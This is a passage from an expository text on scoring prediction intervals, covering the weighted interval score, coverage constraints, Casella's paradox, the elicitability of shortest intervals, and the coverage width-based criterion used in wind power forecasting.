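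A multiplier chosen in this way need not give 95% coverage, even on the data used to choose it. Increasing the multiplier by 1% adds 0.01w to the score of an interval of width w. If the interval extends equally far on each side of the forecast and the outcome is outside it, the nearer bound also moves 0.005w closer to the outcome, which subtracts 40 × 0.005w = 0.2w. The total score is therefore lowest when the intervals that miss make up 0.01/0.2 = 5% of the total width after scaling. More than 5% of the intervals may miss if narrow ones miss more often than wide ones. This may partly explain why the entry's intervals contained too few of the outcomes.

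### Several intervals in one score

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions for the United States and for individual states. Each team supplied a median and 11 central intervals, with target coverage of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, then 95% and 98%. Bracher, Ray and colleagues, in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out the weighted interval score (WIS), which combines all of these:

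WIS = [½|y − q| + Σ (αₖ/2) ISₖ] / (K + ½).

Here y is the outcome, q is the median, K is the number of intervals, and ISₖ is the interval score of the k-th interval, whose target coverage is 1−αₖ. The weight αₖ/2 cancels the 2/αₖ in the penalty, so each unit by which the outcome misses an interval adds 1 before the final division, whatever the target coverage. The weight also multiplies the width, so width counts for less as the target coverage rises.

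Suppose a forecast of weekly deaths has a median of 100, a 50% interval from 80 to 130 and a 90% interval from 50 to 200, and 220 people die.

| Part of the forecast | Unweighted score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 120 | 0.5 | 60 |
| 50% interval | 50 + 4 × 90 = 410 | 0.25 | 102.5 |
| 90% interval | 150 + 20 × 20 = 550 | 0.05 | 27.5 |

The contributions add up to 190. Dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 76 deaths.

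Treating the five values 50, 80, 100, 130 and 200 as quantile forecasts gives the same number. At level τ, the quantile score, or pinball loss, weights the distance between the forecast and the outcome by τ if the outcome is higher and by 1−τ if it is lower. The five scores are 8.5, 35, 60, 67.5 and 19, which again add up to 190, and the WIS is twice their average. With many evenly spaced levels, the WIS approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative probability and a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome, integrated over all values. For a single-number forecast, both scores equal the absolute error, so this forecast scored the same as a point forecast that was wrong by 76 deaths.

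Energy and sales forecasting competitions have used scores closely related to this one. The 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition averaged the quantile scores of 99 percentiles, which gives half the WIS. M5, the successor to M4, used a scaled version with a median and four intervals.

Bracher and colleagues applied the Hub's version of the score, the WIS, to forecasts from the 2016/17 US flu season. Two models, KCDE and SARIMA, issued one-week-ahead intervals of similar average width. SARIMA's 80% intervals covered 88% of outcomes and KCDE's covered all of them, so SARIMA was closer to the target. But KCDE had the better WIS, 0.25 percentage points against 0.35, because outcomes fell outside its intervals less. KCDE would probably have scored better still with slightly narrower 80% intervals, because with no misses their mean interval score was just their mean width.

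They also compared 26 models from that season under several scores, all of which agreed on the best three. Two other models, which had fairly accurate centres but gave too little probability to extreme outcomes, did well on the interval-based scores but exceptionally badly on the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to what happened. The WIS penalises extreme misses less heavily because its penalty grows only in proportion to how far the outcome falls outside an interval. This matters when forecasting some 50 states, since about one outcome a week will fall outside the 98% intervals even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

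### Large and small places

Bracher and colleagues acknowledge that large states and weeks with many deaths dominate an average of raw scores. If two forecasters issue 90% intervals for two states, one with 1,000 deaths and the other with 10, their average scores will usually depend mostly on the first state.

| Forecaster | Large state (1,000 deaths) | Small state (10 deaths) | Mean interval score | Mean score on a log scale |
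|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 to 1,250 | 2 to 5 | 276.5 | 7.61 |
| B | 780 to 1,400 | 8 to 13 | 312.5 | 0.54 |

Forecaster A has the better raw average score even though deaths in the small state were twice its upper bound. Its interval for the large state is 170 deaths narrower, which outweighs the 98 points it loses in the small state.

Taking natural logarithms of the bounds and the outcomes before scoring reverses the ranking. Equal proportional errors then receive equal penalties, so an outcome twice the upper bound adds 20 × ln 2, or 13.9, to the score in either state.

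On a log scale, though, chance can make small places dominate instead. If deaths vary randomly around a known average (a Poisson distribution), their standard deviation is 2 when the average is 4 and 20 when it is 400. Even a perfect forecaster's raw score is then about ten times as high in the larger place. On a log scale, this ratio is roughly reversed, because the standard deviation of the logarithm is about 0.5 in the small place and 0.05 in the large one. Zero has no logarithm, so the scorer must also add a constant such as 1 to every count before taking logs, and the choice of constant matters most where counts are low.

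Bracher and colleagues defend the raw scale, arguing that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. This seems right for a national agency deciding where to send staff and equipment. A log scale is better suited to judging how well a model predicts growth, because a wrong growth rate produces errors proportional to the size of the epidemic.

Scores for longer horizons tend to vary more and can likewise dominate a mean taken over horizons, especially for cumulative deaths, where errors build up. Bracher and colleagues therefore recommend looking at each horizon separately as well.

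### Coverage in GIFT-Eval

GIFT-Eval, a benchmark for general-purpose forecasting models that was widely used in 2025 and 2026, has 97 test configurations built from 23 datasets. *TinyCast* (Steinhauser, 2026) notes that the benchmark scores point accuracy and probabilistic accuracy separately. Its probabilistic ranking uses quantile scores at the nine deciles from 10% to 90%, which makes it closer to the WIS than to M4's measure. Entrants' result files have no field for coverage. They have one for MSIS, but the ranking doesn't use it.

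GIFT-Eval divides the total quantile score in each configuration by the total size of the outcomes, so large series still dominate within a configuration. It then divides each result by the seasonal naive forecast's result and takes the geometric mean across configurations, so a 10% improvement counts equally in each one. Modern Forecasting combined the results from its simulated series similarly, with the correct model as the benchmark.

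TinyCast outputs only the nine deciles, from the 10% to the 90% quantile. The widest central interval these can form is the 80% interval, so a 95% interval requires an assumption about the tails. A good position in the ranking therefore doesn't guarantee good 95% intervals.

### Cooke's objection

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on expert judgement, argues that scores of this kind are generally unfit for evaluating or combining experts. In *Comment on Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2022), Cooke gives the example of an expert who assigns heads a probability of ½ on each of 100 coin tosses. The standard proper scores give this forecast the same score whether a toss lands heads or tails, so the expert's total is the same after 100 heads as after 50 heads and 50 tails. In *Rewarding Honesty vs Rewarding Accuracy* (2022), Cooke says that proper scores were designed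 to encourage experts to state their real beliefs, and that rewarding honesty is different from rewarding accuracy.

Cooke's interval examples use an outcome that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The central 90% interval, from 0.05 to 0.95, has an expected score of 0.95. The interval from 0.1 to 1 has the same width and coverage but an expected score of 1. An expert who claims a 40% chance that the outcome will be exactly 0.5 is badly wrong, but gets an expected score of 0.833, which is better than the correct 90% interval's score.

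The last comparison mixes scores with different penalties, and Cooke accepts that requiring 90% intervals from everyone prevents it. Under that requirement, the single point has an expected score of 5. The other comparison is less troubling if the organiser asked for equal-tailed intervals, because all the misses fall on one side of the interval from 0.1 to 1.

Fixing the levels doesn't solve the problem in another of his examples, which uses the CRPS. One expert spreads all probability evenly between 0 and 0.7, ruling out 30% of the outcomes that can occur, while another spreads it evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, ruling out 60%. Both have an expected CRPS of 0.197, because the second forecast's greater concentration makes up for its greater error.

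Defenders of proper scores can reply that both experts score worse than one who gives the true distribution, whose expected CRPS is 0.167. Bosse and colleagues define a proper score as one for which no forecast has a better expected score than the distribution that generates the data. This definition doesn't determine how a proper score ranks two wrong forecasts. The reply also applies to part of the coin example. If the coin does favour heads, a rival who gives heads a probability of 0.9 will have a squared error of 0.01 on each head, compared with 0.25 for the expert who said ½.

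But this reply depends on having a better forecaster to compare against, and Cooke is right that a score alone may not reveal a bad forecaster. If a forecaster's 90% intervals contain all of 100 independent outcomes and no competitor offers narrower ones, only the number of hits clearly indicates that the intervals are too wide.

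## Coverage as a constraint: the shortest interval that reaches the target

A forecaster can also treat the coverage target as a condition and look for the narrowest interval that satisfies it:

minimise E[u − l] subject to P(l ≤ y ≤ u) ≥ 1 − α.

Here E[u − l] is the expected width, and a method is feasible if its true coverage meets the target. *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* (Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues, 2019) connects this problem to a principle that Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery proposed for forecasts of whole distributions, which is to concentrate the forecast as much as possible, subject to calibration. Askanazi and colleagues derive the interval version of this principle from a game, then argue that it works badly for comparing forecasters.

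### A forecaster against an adversary

The forecaster in the game chooses an interval, and an adversary chooses a price p between zero and infinity. With the signs slightly rearranged, the forecaster's loss is

(u − l) + p × (1 − α − h),

where h is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. At a 90% target, a miss costs the forecaster 0.9p and a hit earns 0.1p. The adversary receives whatever the forecaster pays in this second term. Both players use the same probability distribution for the outcome, so they expect the second term to be p times the shortfall in coverage.

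Suppose the forecaster chooses an interval with 85% coverage. The expected penalty is 0.05p, so the adversary makes p infinite and the forecaster's loss is infinite. With 95% coverage, the expected penalty would be −0.05p, so the adversary sets p to zero. The forecaster then gains nothing from the extra five points of coverage, but the added width still increases the loss. At exactly 90% coverage, the expected penalty is zero for any p, and the loss is just the width. The forecaster therefore chooses the shortest interval with at least 90% coverage.

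In optimisation terms, p is the Lagrange multiplier of the coverage constraint. The shortest interval normally has equal density at its two bounds, and the value of p that produces it is one divided by that density. For a standard normal outcome, the density at the bounds of the 90% interval is 0.103, so p is 9.7. At this value, a small increase in width equals p times the coverage it adds.

The shortest interval depends on the scale of measurement. Askanazi and colleagues note that squaring the bounds of the shortest interval for y may not give the shortest interval for y². For the power cuts, the shortest 90% interval is 0 to 230 minutes, but minimizing width on the logarithm of the duration and converting back gives about 8 to 393 minutes. The equal-tailed interval is the same either way. If the density has two separate peaks, a single interval may have to include an unlikely gap between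 them, and two shorter intervals would reach the target with less total width.

### Why forecasters use the constraint

Users value a coverage constraint mainly because it makes intervals contain the outcome as often as stated. A grid operator who plans reserves around 90% intervals expects demand to fall outside them in about 876 of a year's 8,760 hours. If the intervals covered only 80%, that would happen in 1,752 hours. The mean interval score can still favour intervals that cover too little, as the two forecasters with error standard deviations of 1 and 1.1 showed. A coverage constraint excludes the overconfident forecaster until its intervals are wide enough. It then ranks first, with a width of 3.29 against 3.62 for the other forecaster.

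These two widths also show why intervals are easier to compare at equal coverage. If the errors also have the same shape, the ratio of the widths is the ratio of the standard deviations. Askanazi and colleagues say that the shorter of two calibrated intervals presumably comes from more valuable information. If coverage differs, a 10% difference in width may reflect only a different choice of quantiles.

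The organiser doesn't need to set a penalty for misses either. Such penalties are hard to determine, as the university example showed, while most users can say whether they want 80% or 95% coverage. The constraint still implies a penalty p, equal to one divided by the density at the bounds.

Fan, Ge and Mukherjee (2023), in *UTOPIA*, turn the constrained problem into a method for combining several prediction intervals. They replace true coverage with the share of observations the band contains. That share jumps whenever a bound crosses an observation, which makes the exact problem computationally intractable, so they solve an easier one in two steps. First they find the band with the smallest mean squared half-width that contains every observation. This is a linear programme if the centre is known and the band is a weighted sum of given bands. Then they shrink the band by a common factor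 until it contains only the target share. If the squared half-widths are multiplied by 0.49, for example, every interval becomes 30% narrower.

The second step ensures that the intervals cover the target share of the data even if the model is wrong. But the result may not be the narrowest band with 90% coverage, because the first step fits the band's shape to the most extreme observations. Fan and colleagues suggest truncating outliers when the errors have heavy tails. *Co-optimization for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2026) also handles width and coverage separately. It trains the intervals to be short, including for skewed distributions, and then uses conformal calibration to guarantee average coverage.

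*On some practical challenges of conformal prediction* (2025) proves that, for a given number of observations, no interval that guarantees its coverage for every distribution has the shortest mean width. It advises against aiming for one that does.

### Small shortfalls and excess coverage

Askanazi and colleagues object most strongly to the infinite penalty for a shortfall. With a 90% target, one forecaster of a standard normal outcome might cover 89.9% with a width of 3.28, and another 99% with a width of 5.15. The constraint rules out the first, so the second wins. Hardly any user would prefer the second, and its interval score is also worse (5.21 against 4.13, where lower is better). If both forecasters fall short, both losses are infinite and the rule can't rank them. Confidence interval theory usually requires a minimum coverage, but Askanazi and colleagues see no compelling reason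 to exclude a forecast that falls slightly below it.

The only penalty for coverage above the target is the added width. Consider a forecaster whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 and whose intervals cover 95% of outcomes. Its intervals have a width of 3.14, narrower than the 3.29 of an exact 90% forecaster with a standard deviation of 1. The first forecaster wins, though outcomes fall outside its intervals only half as often as stated, and an operator who takes the 90% literally will hold more reserve than intended. This seems less serious than a shortfall in coverage, and the forecaster still has an incentive to correct it, because it could win by more if it narrowed its intervals.

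One fix is to cap the penalty rate the adversary can set, so that a coverage shortfall has a finite penalty. Askanazi and colleagues try this with the logarithm of the width, where a cap of 1 would penalise one missing percentage point of coverage as much as 1% of extra width. That penalty is too small, because lowering coverage from 95% to 94% shortens the interval for a normal outcome by about 4%. They therefore suggest a cap of at least 5. The right cap depends on the shape of the distribution, which the organiser doesn't know. A forecaster who knew the rule in advance could also exploit it by reporting a single point, because the logarithm of the width falls without limit as the interval shrinks.

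### Casella's paradox

The collapse of the interval to a single point under a fixed penalty for misses is known as Casella's paradox. Casella and colleagues investigated it for Student's t distribution, and Askanazi and colleagues illustrated it with a normally distributed outcome. If the loss is the interval's width plus 9.7 for each miss, minimizing the expected loss gives 90% coverage when the standard deviation is 1, but the same penalty gives very different results when the outcome is harder to forecast.

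| Standard deviation | Expected loss of the correct 90% interval | Expected loss of a single point | Coverage of the best interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.26 | 9.70 | 90% |
| 3 | 10.84 | 9.70 | 52% |
| 4 | 14.13 | 9.70 | 0% (a point) |

At a standard deviation of 3, a point forecast already scores better than the correct interval, and an interval with 52% coverage scores better than both. The adversary in the game prevents this by tripling the penalty per miss to 29.1, which an organiser who fixes one penalty for all days can't do.

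Casella and colleagues proposed a different loss, in which the size term is bounded. One version is w/(w + k), minus 1 if the interval contains the outcome, where w is the width and k is a positive constant. The width term stays below 1 however wide the interval is, so the forecaster no longer has a reason to report a single point. But k is hard to set. For a normal outcome, the best interval under this loss covers at least 94% whatever the value of k, so no choice of k gives a 90% interval.

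Askanazi and colleagues show that the difficulty is general. If a loss depends only on an interval's width and whether it contains the outcome, the interval that minimizes the expected loss has equal density at both bounds, as the shortest interval does. But its coverage depends on the constants in the loss, and the constants that give 90% coverage depend on the unknown distribution.

An organiser can instead aim for a minimum coverage, γ. *Efficient Interval Scoring Rules* (Schlag and van der Weele, 2009) assumes that the outcome lies in a known range. The forecaster earns nothing if the interval misses the outcome or takes up more than a share γ of the range. Otherwise, the payment is the unused part of the range raised to the power (1−γ)/γ, which is 1/9 for γ = 90%. At that setting, a forecaster who thinks all values equally likely does best by covering exactly 90% of the range. With any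 other single-peaked belief, the best interval has at least a 90% chance of containing the outcome, even if the forecaster is averse to risk.

This guarantee comes with excess coverage. If the belief is close to normal with a standard deviation of one twentieth of the range, the best interval covers 99.5%. Schlag and van der Weele prove that no rule whose payment depends only on the interval and on whether it contains the outcome can produce exactly the target coverage for all single-peaked beliefs.

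### A longer interval with less coverage and a better score

The interval score avoids Casella's paradox because its penalty grows with the distance of the miss, but it can rank the shortest interval below a wider one with lower coverage. Askanazi and colleagues give an example with a Beta(1,10) distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and has its highest density at 0. The target is 75%, so the penalty for a miss is 8 times the distance between the outcome and the interval. They compare the shortest interval with one made by shifting the equal-tailed interval upwards. The table also includes the unshifted equal-tailed interval.

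| Interval | Bounds | Coverage | Width | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-tailed | 0.013 to 0.188 | 75% | 0.17 | 0.255 |
| Equal-tailed, shifted upwards | 0.023 to 0.214 | 70% | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Shortest | 0 to 0.129 | 75% | 0.13 | 0.29 |

The shortest interval misses only on the upper side, in the long tail, and these misses add 0.16 to its expected score. The shifted interval misses more often, but 21 of its 30 percentage points of misses are below the lower bound, where the outcome is at most 0.023 from the bound. Its penalties add only 0.07 to its expected score, and this reduction is larger than the increase in width.

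A forecaster who was asked for "a 75% interval" and reported the shortest one has reason to object to this ranking. Askanazi and colleagues attribute it to a difference in targets: the forecaster minimised width, while the score rewards endpoints close to two particular quantiles. Changing the penalties would help only if the organiser knew the shape of the distribution. If small outcomes were the most likely, the shortest interval would be the best report under a penalty of 4 per unit for outcomes above the interval and a prohibitive penalty for outcomes below it. The same penalties would be wrong for a distribution with its long tail on the other side.

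The example is less damaging if the organiser asks for the 12.5% and 87.5% quantiles from the start. The shortest interval is then a wrong answer, because its lower bound is slightly too low and its upper bound is much too low.

### No consistent score for the shortest interval

Askanazi and colleagues wanted a loss whose expected value is lowest for the shortest calibrated interval and that an organiser can compute without knowing the true distribution or the quantiles each forecaster used. None of the losses they examined met both conditions in general, and they suspected the problem might be unsolvable. Brehmer and Gneiting's proof that the shortest interval isn't elicitable rules out such a loss for several broad classes of distributions.

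One of their examples, taken from work by Frongillo and Kash, shows why. Suppose distribution A spreads 90% of the probability evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 10% evenly between 2 and 5. The shortest 90% interval is 0 to 1. Distribution B is the same except that it spreads the 90% evenly between 0 and 2, so its shortest interval is 0 to 2. If the outcome comes from B one time in a thousand and from A otherwise, the interval from 0 to 1 covers 89.955% of outcomes, just short of the target. The shortest interval that reaches the target is then 0 to 2, twice as wide.

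Under a strictly consistent score, the narrow interval would need the better expected score under A, and the wide one would need it under every mixture, however little of B the mixture contains. But the expected score under a mixture is the weighted average of the expected scores under A and B, so if the narrow interval scores better under A, it also scores better under any mixture with a small enough share of B. An average of scores therefore can't reproduce the constraint's jump at exactly 90%. That jump is also why the constraint penalizes small shortfalls so heavily.

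Brehmer and Gneiting prove that no score is consistent for the shortest interval over the class of distributions on the whole numbers that share the same single peak, provided the peak is at 1 or higher. For continuous outcomes, their main condition is that the class contains a distribution with a gap next to its shortest interval, along with its shifted and rescaled versions and their mixtures. Fissler and colleagues show that allowing infinite scores doesn't help if the class includes all distributions with bounded densities. A target of 100% is an exception, because adding an infinite penalty for any miss to a bounded measure of the interval's size gives a consistent score.

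If every distribution is symmetric with a single peak, the shortest interval is the equal-tailed one and the interval score is consistent for it. Brehmer and Gneiting couldn't determine whether the shortest interval has a strictly consistent score for distributions whose density is positive everywhere, such as the mixtures of normal distributions that forecasters often use. Fissler and colleagues leave a similar class open and conjecture that no such score exists there either. The shortest interval shrinks to the mode as the target coverage approaches zero. In line with the conjecture, a later paper, *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021), proves that the mode has no strictly consistent score even when all the densities are continuous with a single peak.

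*Backtesting Systemic Risk Forecasts using Multi-Objective Elicitability* (2021) uses a score with two parts, and compares the second part only when the first is tied. This kind of score works for a restricted version of the problem, where the lower bound of the shortest interval must be some elicitable quantity, such as the mean. The first part then scores the lower bound and the second part scores the upper bound. The method doesn't solve the original problem, where the forecaster is free to choose both bounds.

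One can also check whether an interval is the shortest without scoring it. Fissler and colleagues show that an interval with exactly the target coverage is the shortest if moving it up or down, without changing its width, never raises its coverage. In the Beta example, moving the equal-tailed interval down until it starts at 0 raises its coverage from 75% to 85%, so a shorter interval must exist. An organiser with a long record could apply the same idea by shifting all the intervals by a constant and recounting the hits. The check can expose a fault, but it can't rank two faulty forecasters.

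Askanazi and colleagues conclude that forecasters might do better to publish whole distributions, which can be compared using well-understood scores. Brehmer and Gneiting agree that distributions are the gold standard, but recommend equal-tailed intervals where intervals are needed. An organiser who follows this advice accepts somewhat wider intervals in exchange for a score that rewards honest reports.

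### Fixing the width instead

The constrained problem can also be reversed, so that the organiser fixes the width and the forecaster maximises coverage. Brehmer and Gneiting call the solution the modal interval. If all forecasters of the power cuts had to give an interval 230 minutes wide, the best one would be 0 to 230 minutes, with 90% coverage.

Modal intervals are easy to score because they all have the same prescribed width, so only hits matter. Counting hits is strictly consistent for the modal interval, and Brehmer and Gneiting prove that it is essentially the only score that is. When the shortest 90% interval has the prescribed width, it is also the modal interval. To score shortest intervals by counting hits, however, the organiser would need to know the width that gives 90% coverage, which usually changes from one forecast to the next.

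Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2022), in *Prediction intervals with controlled length in the heteroscedastic Gaussian regression*, relax the condition and fix only the mean width. They argue that a coverage target can produce intervals too wide to be useful when the outcome is hard to predict. They also find that width is easier to control than coverage. In a simulation with five predictors, they estimated the distribution of the outcome from 500 cases, then used further cases to aim for either a mean width of 2 or a miss rate of 17%. If the distribution were known exactly, both aims would give the same intervals. Ten further cases were enough to get the mean width right, but the coverage version needed more than 500 before its results settled.

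The difference arises because the forecaster can calculate an interval's width before seeing the outcome, while estimating coverage requires outcomes, each of which is only a hit or a miss. But stable widths are of limited value to someone who needs 90% coverage, because this design fixes the width and does not control the coverage.

### Quiet and noisy days

The game and the Beta example involve a single distribution. Over many forecasts, a target for average coverage allows coverage to differ from day to day, as in Gneiting and Raftery's simulation. Suppose forecast errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 on half the days and 3 on the other half, and the forecaster knows in advance which kind of day is coming.

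With 90% intervals on both kinds of day, the widths are 3.29 on quiet days and 9.87 on noisy ones. The density at the bounds is 0.103 on quiet days but only 0.034 on noisy ones. Adding 0.1 to the width on a quiet day therefore raises coverage by about one percentage point, while taking 0.1 off on a noisy day lowers it by a third of a point. A forecaster who has to meet only an average coverage target can therefore reduce the average width by narrowing the intervals on noisy days and widening those on quiet days by a smaller amount. The gain stops when the densities at the bounds are equal. Denis and colleagues derive the general rule that the best intervals contain exactly the values whose density on the day exceeds one common threshold, which is 0.049 in this example.

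| Method | Coverage, quiet days | Coverage, noisy days | Mean width | Mean interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on average, least mean width | 96% | 84% | 6.27 | 8.58 |
| 90% on each kind of day | 90% | 90% | 6.58 | 8.25 |
| 90% on average, same width every day | 100% | 80% | 7.69 | 10.53 |

The first method reduces mean width by 0.31 by widening the intervals on quiet days to 4.09 and narrowing those on noisy days to 8.45. About four in five of its misses come on noisy days, when outcomes land furthest from the interval. This raises the mean penalty by 0.64, about twice the reduction in width, so the second method has the better mean interval score.

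Both rankings are calculated correctly. If every day and every miss counts equally, 96% coverage on easy days and 84% on difficult days gives the shortest average interval that reaches 90%. An operator who needs the interval most on difficult days wants nearly the opposite. The third method, a band of constant width like the New England one, comes last on both measures, which shows that even a constraint on average coverage works better than ignoring the difference between days.

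If quiet and noisy days come in random order, the first method's hits are independent and occur 90% of the time, so it would pass a test based only on the record of hits. Christoffersen's stricter condition excludes it, but to test that condition the evaluator has to know which days the forecaster expected to be noisy.

### Constraints by group

The target can instead be set for each group separately. Requiring 90% coverage on quiet days and 90% on noisy days gives the second method in the table, which has a mean width 5% greater than the average constraint requires. This is the same as playing the adversary's game separately for each kind of day, with a penalty per miss of 9.7 on quiet days and 29.1 on noisy days.

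Someone has to choose the groups, however. Dividing the New England year by hour of the day and season gives 96 groups with only about 91 hours each. Even if those hours were independent, the standard error of coverage in each group would be about three percentage points. Broader groups give more precise estimates, but the original problem can return inside a group. If the "noisy" group includes days with standard deviations of 2 and 4, the narrowest intervals that cover 90% of the group again give too little coverage on the hardest days. A fine grid is probably less useful than a few groups chosen because the user's decisions differ between them, such as summer evenings for an operator worried about shortages.

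Group targets also don't stop a forecaster from shifting coverage between cases at random. Min, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*, describe two doctors who must give recovery-time intervals with 60% coverage. Within four years, 60% of patients recover, and within five years, 80% do. One doctor tells every patient "0 to 4 years". The other tells a random three quarters of patients "0 to 5 years" and the rest "zero". The second doctor's coverage is also 60% (0.75 × 80%), but the mean width is 3.75 years instead of 4. Because the second doctor chooses patients at random, coverage is also 60% in any group with the same recovery percentages.

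The trick works only when a small increase in width raises coverage a lot. Min and colleagues prove that it makes intervals wider on average if the error measure is normally distributed. But when they added a bias to ten real datasets to imitate a wrong model, it reduced the mean width on nine of them, by up to 5%, with almost no change in coverage.

The interval score favors the first doctor over the second. At a 60% target, it adds 5 for each year by which an interval misses, and the first doctor's expected score is better by at least 0.25, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. For evaluators who prefer to keep coverage and width, Min and colleagues propose running a method several times on the same case and reporting the variance of the widths. This variance is zero for any method that always gives the same interval for the same data. A positive value doesn't prove cheating,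 since some respectable methods also involve chance in their training, but it is a reason to check where the narrower intervals came from.

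## The coverage width-based criterion in wind power forecasting

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights to lower a single number, the loss. To train a network to produce intervals, a forecaster has to combine width and coverage in that number. Khosravi, Nahavandi and colleagues (2011), in *Lower Upper Bound Estimation Method for Construction of Neural Network-Based Prediction Intervals*, proposed a method for this, usually called LUBE. Their network has two outputs, one for each bound. The data contain outcomes but no correct bounds, so the network learns from the width and coverage of its own intervals.

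The loss is the coverage width-based criterion (CWC). If W is the mean width divided by the range of the outcomes, and c is the empirical coverage, the CWC is

- W, if c is at least 1 − α
- W × (1 + e^(η(1 − α − c))), if c is below 1 − α.

Lower values of the criterion are better. Once coverage reaches the target, the criterion depends only on width, as in the constrained problem. Below the target, the constant η determines how fast the penalty grows as coverage falls. Khosravi and colleagues proposed setting η to 50.

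Suppose a wind farm's output ranges from 0 to 100 MW and its 90% intervals are 30 MW wide on average, so W is 0.30.

| Coverage | Width multiplied by | CWC |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 1 | 0.30 |
| 89.9% | 2.05 | 0.62 |
| 89% | 2.65 | 0.79 |
| 85% | 13.2 | 3.95 |
| 80% | 149 | 44.8 |

Each further percentage point of coverage below the target multiplies the exponential term by about 1.65. With η at 10, coverage of 85% would give a CWC of only 0.79. But no choice of η removes the jump at the target, because the exponential term starts at 1 when coverage falls below it, which doubles the score.

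Coverage changes only when a bound crosses an outcome, so the loss has no useful slope for adjusting the network's bounds. Khosravi and colleagues therefore used simulated annealing, which tries random changes to the weights and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. *Combined nonparametric prediction intervals for wind power generation* (Khosravi and Nahavandi, 2013) adapted LUBE to wind power, where forecast errors don't follow a standard distribution, and combined the intervals of several networks. *ANN-based interval forecasting of streamflow discharges using the LUBE method and MOFIPS* (Taormina and Chau) applied LUBE to river flow.

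Because the CWC multiplies the penalty by the width W, it falls to zero, its best possible value, when both outputs are the same number, even if the interval never contains the outcome. Kabir, Khosravi and colleagues (2019) report in *Optimal Uncertainty-guided Neural Network Training* that training with the original loss frequently ended with such zero-width intervals.

### Pinson and Tastu's counterexample

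Khosravi and co-authors used the coverage width-based criterion (CWC) both to tune intervals and to choose the best forecasting method. In *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”*, Pinson and Tastu (2014) showed that the CWC isn't a proper score, because a forecaster who knows the true distribution can get a worse CWC than one who issues useless intervals.

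In their example, the outcome x lies between 0 and 1 and has the density 12(x − ½)². This density is U-shaped, zero in the middle and highest at the two ends. The probability that the outcome is at most x is 4(x − ½)³ + ½. Setting this to 0.05 and 0.95 gives the equal-tailed 90% interval, which runs from 0.017 to 0.983. Its coverage is exactly 90%, so its CWC equals its width, 0.966.

A second forecaster ignores the distribution and reports the whole range from 0 to 1 on a random 90% of occasions and the single value 0.5 on the rest. The outcome always falls within the whole range and never equals 0.5, so coverage is again 90%. The mean width is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so the second forecaster gets the better score.

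Pinson and Tastu recommended a proper score such as Winkler's instead. At a 90% target, the interval score adds 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval. For the equal-tailed interval, that distance is at most 0.017, and the expected penalty is also 0.017, which gives an expected score of about 0.98. The second forecaster's single value misses by 0.375 on average, so the expected score is 0.9 + 0.1 × 20 × 0.375 = 1.65.

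| Forecast | Coverage | Mean width | CWC | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-tailed 90% interval | 90% | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.98 |
| Whole range nine times in ten, otherwise 0.5 | 90% | 0.900 | 0.900 | 1.65 |
| Whole range every time | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

The interval score ranks the random forecaster last, behind even someone who reports the whole range every time.

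The exponential penalty does not apply in this example because both forecasters meet the target. Replacing it with a hard constraint on average coverage would therefore still favor the random forecaster. The trick also works when coverage is above 90%. A forecaster who reports the whole range 96% of the time exceeds the target by six points, and the mean width of 0.96 is still below 0.966.

The trick depends on the U-shaped density. Like the second doctor's trick with recovery times, it works only where a little extra width adds a lot of coverage, as at the ends of this range. If the outcome is normally distributed and a forecaster reports a single point on 5% of days, the other intervals have to cover 94.7% to keep the average at 90%, and the mean width rises from 3.29 to 3.68 standard deviations. If all outcomes between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the trick doesn't change the mean width.

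The distribution of wind power may sometimes be close to U-shaped, since a wind farm produces nothing in light wind and can't exceed its capacity in strong wind. A forecast for a particular hour usually narrows the possibilities more than that. The U-shaped example still shows that a lower CWC doesn't always mean a better forecast.

### The reply and the revised criterion

Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014) replied in a short note, *Closure to the Discussion of “Prediction Intervals for Short-Term Wind Farm Generation Forecasts”*. They analysed how the CWC had affected the quality of the intervals in their two wind power papers and discussed other ways to construct and evaluate intervals.

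Kabir and colleagues, who include both of them, later described a revised CWC that adds the penalty to the width instead of multiplying. Below the target, it is

W + e^(η(1 − α − c)).

When coverage is at or above the target, the score is still W. Intervals of zero width now get a very large score, which closes the loophole. Kabir and colleagues say that this change resolved most of the controversies. It doesn't resolve the one Pinson and Tastu raised, because neither of their forecasters incurs a penalty, so their scores are still their widths, 0.966 and 0.9.

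The revised version also has a larger jump. In the wind farm example, the score is 0.30 at 90% coverage but 1.35 at 89.9%. A third version subtracts 1 from the exponential, so the penalty starts at zero and the score at 89.9% coverage is 0.35. The penalty is still steep enough to hold coverage at the target. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 10% of the range, lowering coverage from 90% to 89% reduces W by about 0.01 but adds a penalty of 0.65.

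Kabir and colleagues also describe a practical form of the fault that Pinson and Tastu identified. Networks trained only on width and average coverage can reach the target with narrow intervals by leaving the difficult cases uncovered. The misses are then large and come during sudden rises and falls, when an operator most needs a warning. This is the same shift of coverage from noisy days to quiet ones that reduces mean width under an average constraint, and it requires neither a U-shaped density nor randomness.

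Several groups responded by putting the distance between missed observations and their intervals back into the loss. Kabir and colleagues describe a loss by Wan and co-authors that adds the absolute coverage error to a multiple of the mean interval score. Kabir and colleagues' own loss includes this distance and aims for coverage slightly above the target, because coverage often falls a little on new data. On wind power and electricity demand, it raised the share of training runs converging from 99.2% to 99.8%.

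### Penalties that suit gradient descent

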